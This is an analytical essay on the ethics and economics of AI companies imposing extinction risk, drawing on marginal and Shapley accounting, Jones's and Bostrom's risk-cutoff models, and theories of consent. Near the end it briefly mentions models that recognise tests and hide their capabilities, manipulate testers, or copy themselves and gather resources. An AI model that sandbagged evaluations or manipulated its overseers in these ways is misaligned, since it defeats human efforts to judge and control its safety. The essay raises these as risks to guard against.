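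Anthropic has built marginal reasoning into its rules. It used to commit to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the industry, reasoning that overall risk depends on many developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. This is looser than the subtraction above, because a risk can look small beside everyone else's and still add to the total. For example, adding a tenth of a percentage point to a 20 percent risk means 8.3 million more expected deaths. However, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to explicitly approve the risk report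 when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That rating is consistent with Amodei's 25 percent because it covers the models Anthropic has now, whereas his figure covers whatever anyone may build later.

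Marginal reasoning also assumes that small changes in conduct alter the odds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy says he aims to reduce risk "on the margin" and rejects the idea of a "logistic success curve". On such a curve, the chance of survival stays near zero until safety measures become dramatically better than today's, and then climbs steeply. Modest improvements achieve almost nothing at the bottom of the curve, but somebody who puts the risk at 25 percent is not at the bottom. The slope of a logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which at 25 percent is three quarters of its maximum, so modest improvements or lapses should matter a good deal. The exception is a speaker whose 25 percent means "probably easy, possibly hopeless", because a little more care might make no difference in either case.

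### Dividing the total instead

When several parties contribute to one harm, counting only each party's marginal contribution can assign no harm to any of them. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each release the same harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage, worth 10 million units. If any one of them held back, the other nine would still cause the same damage, so each person's marginal harm is zero.

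The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the total among the contributors by averaging how much each adds on arrival across every possible order of arrival. Each of the ten comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each is responsible for 1 million units.

Marginal accounting can also overcount risk. Suppose either of two companies would create a 5 percent risk alone, but together they race and create a 20 percent risk. Removing either company lowers the risk by 15 points, so their marginal risks sum to 30 points, more than the total of 20. The Shapley value assigns each company 10 points, the average of the 5 it adds when it arrives first and the 15 it adds when it arrives second. The two methods agree when each company adds the same amount of risk regardless of which others are present, but that does not describe the AI industry well.

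A company's marginal risk and its Shapley share can even have opposite signs. Suppose the risk is zero if nobody builds the technology, 20 percent if only a reckless company does, 10 percent if only a careful one does, and 19 percent if both do. The careful company's marginal risk is minus one point, so it saves 83 million expected lives. Its Shapley share is the average of plus 10 and minus 1, or 4.5 points, so it is responsible for about 370 million expected deaths. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics has this form, since the company takes its rivals as given while the critics start from a world in which nobody is building superintelligence.

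The marginal figure is the right guide for a company deciding alone. If the reckless company will carry on regardless, the careful one's departure raises the risk from 19 to 20 percent, whatever its Shapley share. Sempere nevertheless recommends the Shapley value for decisions too. In his example, twenty people can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or work separately and produce 10 units each. If they count marginal contributions, each compares 100 with 10 and joins, so together they produce 100 units when they could have produced 200. Each person's Shapley share of the project is only 5 units, so people who count shares work separately. But this improves the result only if all twenty change their method together, because one person who leaves the joint project alone gains 10 units and loses the group 100.

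Shared accounting is therefore most useful when the parties can coordinate, or when someone has to apportion blame or costs afterwards. The replaceability defence depends mainly on whether a company may treat its rivals' conduct as fixed, and on whether Derek Parfit was right that people can act wrongly together even when none of them individually makes a difference.

A company's share of the deaths also depends on who else counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, one employer and three interchangeable applicants produce something together, and the employer's share is 75 percent while each applicant's is 8.3 percent. If the employer were instead an indispensable chip supplier and the applicants were three interchangeable laboratories, the supplier would be responsible for 75 percent of the harm. Dividing two billion deaths by the number of AI companies leaves out the chipmakers,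 the investors and the governments that permit the work.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

A 10 percent chance of extinction implies 830 million expected deaths, although in the event either everyone would die or no one would. A war certain to kill 830 million people has the same expected deaths, but it would leave nearly 7.5 billion people to rebuild and to prevent another. That seems a strong reason to think the gamble on extinction is worse. Someone might still prefer the gamble because it has a 90 percent chance of harming no one. Anyone who thinks one is worse than the other needs an argument beyond expected deaths.

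A death count also leaves out what happens to survivors. If AI systems took over and left every person alive, the count would be zero, even though people might have permanently lost any say over their future.

The largest omission is everyone who would have lived later. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion (10^16) more people could live on Earth. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with about 8,000 if we count only people alive today.

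The argument for counting future people is that a life is worth no less for being lived later, and that extinction, unlike any smaller disaster, would prevent all future lives. Many people object that nobody wrongs a person who never comes to exist. The totals also depend on guesses about populations over very long periods. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies. With those estimates, even an extinction probability of 10^−30 implies trillions of expected deaths, and taking such sums literally would make everyday decisions impossible. Häggström sympathizes with the long view but now considers it "an impractical detour" when the people at risk include his readers and their families.

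The charge of inconsistency does not depend on counting future people. Including them, on Bostrom's lower estimate, multiplies every figure for expected deaths from extinction by about 1.2 million, but it does not change whether a company raises or lowers the risk. If a company adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the 8.3 million expected deaths among people already alive are enough to require a justification. Counting future people matters more when weighing the danger against the lives AI might save, because someone who counts them has much less to lose by waiting.

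## Could the benefits of AI justify odds this high?

An AI company that raises the risk of extinction can defend itself if the benefits outweigh the added risk. Executives describe very large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. He has personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

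Whether such hopes can justify a 10 or 25 percent chance of disaster depends partly on what happens to people without AI. Häggström compares the companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger refuses because she will be fine if she waits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, who will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. Someone who accepts a high risk for that reason may care about other people just as much as someone who refuses it.

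### The Faust parameter

In early 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined his "Faust parameter" in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, which is the more useful sense here.

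A Faust parameter is a limit on acceptable risk rather than an estimate of actual risk, though some of Aaronson's readers confused the two. He then gave an estimate, also about 2 percent, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favored going ahead with "extreme caution".

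Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is 5 to 12.5 times Aaronson's limit. Häggström does not state his own limit but puts it well below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. Thirty-five releases at 2 percent each would leave humanity with slightly less than an even chance of survival, so the limit has to cover the whole course of development.

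Aaronson gave his 2 percent limit as a personal judgment, without deriving it. Economists have tried to work out what the limit should be.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple case. Suppose AI raises the growth of consumption to 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years, but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year that it runs. Jones says he made up the 1 percent for illustration. Society should keep the AI running as long as

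growth rate ≥ annual extinction risk × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With growth at 10 percent and risk at 1 percent, it pays to continue until v reaches 10. It will get there eventually, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from becoming richer still.

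How soon it gets there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function, which converts a person's consumption c into a measure of how good a year of life is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. At γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should not start the AI at any of these three values of γ, because v is already above the new limit of 5.

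When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. Take γ = 2 and set today's consumption to 1. To match the observed value of life, ū must be 7, so a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth. Someone whose standard of living would otherwise never change could rationally accept about a 14 percent chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver much of that gain anyway, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

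That last figure comes from Jones's second model, in which society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking if the death rate stays at 1 percent a year and if it falls to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, lifespan doubled |
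|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than extra wealth does because they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change how long people can expect to live, whereas more wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. At γ = 2, doubling the lifespan raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent, while replacing rapid growth with infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1 percent.

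For anyone whose γ is 2 or more, economic growth alone cannot justify even the bottom of Amodei's range. Growth combined with a doubled lifespan can justify the top of it, though at γ = 3 by only 1.5 percentage points. A person with γ close to 1 would accept a 25 percent risk for growth alone. Jones finds values of γ that low unappealing, because at γ = 1 or below any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. He also points out that poor people have more to gain from such a gamble than rich people. By that reasoning, the very wealthy heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious, at least where money is concerned.

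### What the cutoffs leave out

Jones acknowledges two omissions. His planner counts only expected deaths, so the cutoffs are too high for anyone who thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The models also leave out the option of making AI safer first, by spending money or waiting.

Jones's later lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list his paper *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* The values of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* already suggest spending a great deal. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Removing a 1 percent risk of dying is then worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption. That would justify spending up to a quarter of consumption each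 year for ten years, provided the spending removed the risk.

The benefits of AI can't justify risks that a company could reasonably have avoided. If a cure for cancer is worth a 25 percent risk of extinction, the same cure at a 15 percent risk is better. A company that could reasonably have reduced the risk to 15 percent therefore can't use the cure to justify the other ten percentage points. Similarly, the benefits of a dangerous operation may justify offering it, but they don't excuse a surgeon who fails to sterilize the instruments.

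### A test based on years of life

Bostrom leaves wealth aside and asks how long people now alive can expect to live. He adopts what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give them L years instead, and that with probability p it kills everyone at once. Building it increases life expectancy if

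(1 − p) × L > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/L

If people who survived the arrival of superintelligence would live another 50 years on average, the highest acceptable risk is 20 percent. If they would live another 80, it is 50 percent. Bostrom's main case assumes 1,400 years, which is how long they would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is then 97.1 percent, or 98.6 percent if life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now.

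By this test, a 10 percent risk is worth taking if success would give people more than 44 years left to live on average, and a 25 percent risk if it would give them more than 53. This is the strongest form of the case for accepting Amodei's odds. It requires only about 13 extra years per person, rather than immortality or a galactic civilization, and the only value it appeals to is wanting people to live. The case is stronger still if some of the 25 percent consists of disasters that leave most people alive.

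However, curing diseases is not the same as stopping ageing. If ageing remains untreated and success adds only 20 years of life, Bostrom's cutoff falls to 33.3 percent. If cures added only 10 years, the top of Amodei's range would exceed the cutoff.

The test also assumes that every extra year is worth as much as the last. At L = 80, a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying immediately therefore counts as a fair bet, but Bostrom says few people would accept it. In his later models, he gives additional years less value. He uses the same kind of curve that Jones applies to consumption, with γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics research. Applying that curve directly to the years in the simple test gives the following limits.

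| Average years left if AI succeeds | Limit if all years count equally | Limit if later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 15% |
| 60 | 33% | 26% |
| 80 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% |

Discounting makes a bigger difference to the most extreme result. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and the limit of 97 percent falls to about 44 percent. That is still well above any probability Amodei or Musk has stated.

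More strangely, the test counts only the total number of years lived. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a plan that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass, because total life expectancy would rise. Hardly anyone would call that plan caring, so passing the test cannot be enough to make a gamble acceptable, though failing it would be a serious objection to it.

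### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's choice of which people, and which of their interests, to count. Many people want their grandchildren's grandchildren to exist, and Bostrom gives that wish no weight in his figures. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom says nothing about their consent. Calculations of life expectancy cannot settle whether any benefit can justify a risk that people have not agreed to.

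Commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on any slim chance of immortality, since they too were all going to die, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position, and that in practice voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

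The reply is fair but limited. Parents can reasonably want a cure for a sick child, and a view that gave their wish no weight because future populations may be enormous would be hard to accept. Bostrom also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early success and the least to lose from a failure. When healthy people recommend patience, they are partly recommending it on behalf of others who will not live to see the result. But these points show only that the interests of living people matter a lot, while Bostrom's very high cutoffs depend on counting only those interests.

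### When waiting is better

The 97 percent limit applies to a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Bostrom considers that choice artificial and spends most of his paper on when to build it. If safety research lowers the risk every year, each year of waiting improves the odds for people who survive it, but others die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research removes half each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and the best course is to go ahead at once. With a tenth removed each year, the same formula gives no delay at 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, and about 2.8 years at 25 percent, the high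 end.

The timing of the delay also matters, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system and can test it before releasing it widely. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and very slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause in that scenario lasts about 1.3 years. Across all eight of his scenarios, it ranges from nothing to 1.3 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before using it fully. If tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

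One of his simplifications favors haste. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that a constant 2.5 percent of them die each year. The actual rate is about 0.7 percent, or 60 million people a year, because most people are not yet old. His basic model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. If a tenth of the risk is removed each year, the model favors waiting only when the risk is above about 19 percent. With the real death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 percent, so the model favors waiting across Amodei's whole range. At a 10 percent risk, the best delay rises from zero to roughly five years. Five years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the correction is still large.

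### The break-even point for a year's delay

The same comparison is possible without Bostrom's model. If AI would have prevented every one of the year's 60 million deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 83 million lives in expectation, a net gain of 23 million. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves about 42 million and the net loss is about 18 million. The two sides balance at

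60 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The exact figure is slightly lower because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk after waiting is 24 percent, the break-even figure is about 0.55 percentage points.

The higher the odds an executive states, the easier it is to justify delay. At 25 percent, a year of extra work has to remove only about 3 percent of the risk to lower it by 0.7 percentage points. At 10 percent it has to remove about 7 percent, and at Aaronson's 2 percent, more than a third. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can reasonably oppose delay for the sake of the sick, but that argument is much harder to make for someone who says 25 percent.

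Amodei thinks extra time could reduce the risk by well more than the break-even amount. He writes that if slowing down gave developers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk". Suppose a two-year delay removed only a tenth of a 25 percent risk of extinction. At most 120 million people would die because of the delay, and it would save about 208 million lives in expectation. He also says that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. This is consistent with the calculation, which counts a delay as beneficial only if it makes AI safer.

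The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of which make delay look worse than it is, and others better. As Bostrom acknowledges, AI could not save everyone from the first day, because new treatments need trials and then have to reach patients all over the world. Doctors and researchers could also keep using existing models while the development of stronger ones slowed. Both points reduce the benefits lost to delay. But delay can also add risks. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers, that computing power might build up and make later progress more abrupt, or that a short pause might become a permanent ban. Any estimate of how much an actual pause would reduce risk has to subtract these dangers. The 0.7-point figure also assumes that AI is delayed everywhere. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the world loses less than a year of benefits, but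 it may gain very little safety.

The result also depends on whether one counts lives or years of life. If AI only postpones death a little, counting years makes delay less harmful relative to extinction, because most people who die each year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. If AI gives everyone 1,400 years, the old lose as much by missing it as the young do, and the break-even point returns to 0.7.

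| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Loss if everyone dies | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 60 million lives | 8.3 billion lives | 0.7 points |
| Years of life, if AI gives the dying 10 more years | 600 million years | At least 332 billion years | 0.2 points at most |
| Years of life, if AI gives everyone 1,400 years | 84 billion years | 11.6 trillion years | 0.7 points |
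| Present and future lives, on Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 | 60 million lives | 10 million billion lives | 0.0000006 points |

These rows leave out the better life that survivors would miss during the delay. If AI made life twice as good but left people with only 50 years, going without that improvement for one year would be a hundredth as great a loss to each person as extinction, adding about a percentage point to the break-even figure. If people had 1,400 years left, a one-year delay would barely change the figure.

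One of Jones's results appears to count against waiting, even though concern for future people seems to favor it. When he gives the future much more weight and also lets AI halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This is because society in his model either adopts AI now or never has it, so refusing deprives every later generation of longer lives. A delay would not, since people born in 2200 will get the same treatments whether researchers find them in 2035 or 2040, as long as humanity survives. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to allow for pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pause is best in certain cases.

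Something else might destroy humanity while it waits to build superintelligence, which gives those who care most about the distant future one strong reason not to wait forever. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2 percent even before he considered AI, and a safe superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs these other dangers against the risk of AI itself. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only while each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that something else destroys humanity that year. Binder was surprised at how easily a final risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

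## May anyone impose a risk of this size on people who have not agreed to it?

A risk that is reasonable to take with one's own life may be wrong to impose on other people. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

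Hansson also doubts that expected deaths are the right guide to a unique catastrophe. A policy that minimizes expected deaths from road accidents will almost certainly minimize actual deaths too, because luck evens out over thousands of crashes, but it can't even out over a single extinction.

An AI executive shares the danger he creates, which is some evidence that he is sincere but doesn't give him permission to impose it on others. In Häggström's story, a taxi driver who could save five minutes by crossing an opening drawbridge risks dying with his passengers, and he still asks them first. Häggström thinks Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver because nobody has reliable odds for AI, the stakes are far larger, and Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people concerned. The point about stakes is debatable, since AI's potential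 benefits are also much larger than five minutes saved, but the point about asking doesn't depend on the size of the benefits.

### Why nobody can forbid all imposed risk

Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that someone there will die, and every airliner is a small danger to the people beneath it. Hansson writes that if everyone put at risk had a veto, one person could stop a neighbor from driving, and the neighbor could stop that person from heating his house with coal.

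Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a classic defense of individual rights, finds no principled way to say how small the risk of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it violates no one's rights. In a tradition that treats the theft of a pin as a violation, no harm is too small to count, so there is no obvious way to choose a minimum probability. He notes that a society may permit mines and railways because they are useful, while forbidding compulsory Russian roulette, even if the revolver has so many chambers that it is no more dangerous to a passerby than a train.

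A 10 percent risk of death for everyone is too high to count as negligible under any plausible threshold. A defender of AI therefore has to argue that AI, like the railway, is very useful and imposes its risks on acceptable terms. Philosophers disagree about what those terms are.

### Paying people for the danger

Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act. Society can prohibit it, permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone harmed, or permit it if he compensates everyone exposed to the risk. He sees several problems with letting people do as they like and pay afterwards. Money can't make up for some injuries, and the person responsible may not have enough to pay. The prospect of injury also causes fear. A man who hears that someone may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 will spend the month afraid. People who were afraid but escaped injury will receive nothing.

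If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay compensation or receive it. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while still alive, the right to any compensation due on their deaths, but a promise to pay after extinction is worth nothing to a buyer.

The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. Jones uses a figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American, so a 10 percent risk of death would require paying each person at least $1 million. That amount is a minimum because people demand more for each percentage point as a risk grows. Paying every American $1 million would take about $340 trillion, which is more than ten times what the country produces in a year and more than any company could pay.

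Executives might reply that the cures compensate people for the risk. But Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which leaves a person just barely glad that the thing happened, from the price she would have negotiated beforehand. A company that decides alone what people will get in return denies them the chance to bargain. Nozick also allows compensation afterwards only where prior agreement is impossible or very costly. Negotiating with eight billion individuals would meet that condition, but negotiating with their governments might be feasible.

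### A fair system of mutual risk

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to danger by others. A greater total benefit is not enough to override that right, because one person could then be made to suffer for another's gain. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed is too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey. Hansson therefore judges the whole system of risk-taking rather than each risk separately. A person who accepts the danger from other people's cars may in return expose them to the danger from hers. Someone who lives beside a factory whose goods she never buys may use goods from a factory near somebody else's home.

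Under Hansson's preliminary rule, the system must benefit each person exposed to the risk, and it must be fair. He adds fairness to rule out an imagined society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Every member gains, but the lower class gets far too little of the benefit.

A person's age heavily affects whether taking a 10 percent risk of death from AI is to her advantage. By Bostrom's test, which compares expected years of life, someone with 60 years left breaks even only if successful AI would give her about 67, while someone with five years left needs fewer than six. Nearly everyone could come out ahead in expectation if AI stopped ageing, but many young people would lose if it cured only a few diseases.

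The condition of fairness is harder to meet. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but people outside the AI industry may not impose a 10 percent risk of death on its executives in return. A farmer in Malawi would face as much danger as a shareholder in California, but the profits would reach the shareholder first, and no institution guarantees the farmer a share of the cures. Hansson's rule therefore excludes the gamble on present terms, though governments could change those terms by creating such guarantees.

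### What each person could reject

Contractualists hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person separately, under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They do not let many small benefits add up to outweigh one large harm. The philosopher Johann Frick extended this view to risk, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains and criticizes his version.

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyzes one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. An "ex post" contractualist judges the vaccines by their outcomes and chooses the first, because with the second some child will almost certainly die. Frick's "ex ante" view discounts each child's complaint by the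 probability of the harm. It favors the second vaccine because it is the better bet for every child, and whatever happens, we can tell each child that we acted in their interest.

Frick's children face certain death without a vaccine, and their risk is a hundredth of the one under discussion, so the case gives only limited support to an executive who thinks AI is a good bet for everyone. AI is also not the better bet for everyone if it brings only modest cures. When interests diverge in this way, the theory requires choosing the option against which the strongest individual complaint is weakest. Suppose that expected years of life measure the strength of a complaint. A child with 70 years ahead of her loses seven expected years to a 10 percent risk of death. A patient who will otherwise die this year, and whom AI could give 20 more years, loses 18 expected years if nobody builds it, after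 allowing for the same risk. The patient has the stronger complaint, and because complaints do not add up, it makes no difference that billions of people are in the child's position. A theory meant to protect individuals could therefore justify exposing everyone to a 10 percent risk of death for the sake of one dying patient.

Contractualists can resist this conclusion by arguing that a complaint against being killed is stronger than a complaint against not being saved. They can also point out that there will always be dying patients, so a principle that permitted this gamble would permit the next one. They can argue that anyone could reasonably reject such a principle, because following it would eventually kill nearly everybody.

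Rüger rejects Frick's view for a different reason. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them fragile. The villain will either shoot the person in the fragile box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive behind heavier glass but be disfigured. Disfigurement lowers their well-being to 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If everyone can see who is in the fragile box, Frick's view implies that the villain should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the fragile box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the same view implies that the villain may kill her. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter. His objection has little force in the case of extinction, where no hidden victim dies for the others' benefit. But it does apply to lesser catastrophes, such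 as an engineered plague that kills some people while the rest enjoy the benefits of AI.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also cannot explain why society owes compensation to victims of useful but risky practices. Survivors of such a plague would surely think the companies owed them something.

An executive's "10 percent" is a credence, or degree of belief, but *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people happen to know. If the methods for controlling AI already either work or fail, the objective risk may be close to zero or close to certainty. Nobody knows which it is, so nobody can say which complaint to discount.

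### Consent without a veto

Häggström reaches a similar view of vetoes by starting from medicine. A patient may refuse an operation, but if every person could veto a large engineering project, none would ever go ahead. If people cannot refuse, their agreement should not be called "informed consent". He thinks geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the Earth's climate, is perhaps the closest parallel to AI, because it too would affect practically everyone.

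He thinks the companies still need collective consent, given through democratic elections in which the risk from AI is central to the campaign and voters know the subject well. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed. He thinks consent would be necessary even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society.

Elections would not secure everyone's consent. A majority in the United States cannot consent for people in India, and a voter on the losing side has not agreed to the risk. But democracies do impose dangers on minorities, and they have procedures for doing so. On Canvey Island, on the Thames in Britain, people lived beside hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged it barely tolerable. The residents had no individual veto, but their representatives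 could question the figures and demand changes. AI companies have set their own limits, and the public has had no comparable government decision to contest.

Häggström also argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and that the tests they used in 2025 could not show this. He reasons that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Testing also requires giving staff access to the model, which is already dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people.

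How much proof of safety people may demand depends on what they stand to lose. In an example from Hansson, a man who has checked that a revolver is empty may say that he knows it is. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and begin talking about probabilities. The standard for a model that could kill everyone may therefore be much higher than the standard for an ordinary product. Nobody can prove a new technology safe, but the standard need not be certainty, so it need not amount to a ban.

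The builders of the atomic bomb faced a similar problem, because some of them feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their 1946 report by calling further work "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and released it while also asking for more research.

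### Thirty-five releases

Asking for proof one model at a time creates another problem, because a risk that seems acceptable for each release may not be acceptable for all of them. If each release has a probability r of causing catastrophe, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe over n releases is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each release carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the probability that humanity survives 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 0.493, so the chance of catastrophe is about 51 percent. It is 18 percent after ten releases and 87 percent after a hundred. Häggström counts the releases of all companies together. Keeping the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases would require a risk of no more than about 0.06 percent per release, or 1 in 1,700.

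The same formula shows how small risks can add up to a large one. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over 35 releases is 0.8 percent per release, so each company could truthfully say that its next model is more than 99 percent safe.

The sum exaggerates the danger if every model shares the same possible flaw. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the training method they share produces hostile systems. If it does not, the thirty-fifth model is as safe as the first, so the total risk stays near 2 percent. Each harmless release would then be evidence that the method is safe, but weak evidence if the flaw appears only in models more capable than any so far. Minor updates to an existing model also add much less risk than a new frontier model does.

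Nozick noticed long before AI that many acts may each be too safe to worry about but dangerous together. Forbidding all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to decide which to allow. A company that looks only at its own next model cannot make that decision.

### Limits in other industries

Axios noted that in ordinary life almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published far lower limits in 2001. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk in society's wider interest. It considers a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site as intolerable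 if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. These are guidelines, and risks in most British industries are far below the tolerable maximum.

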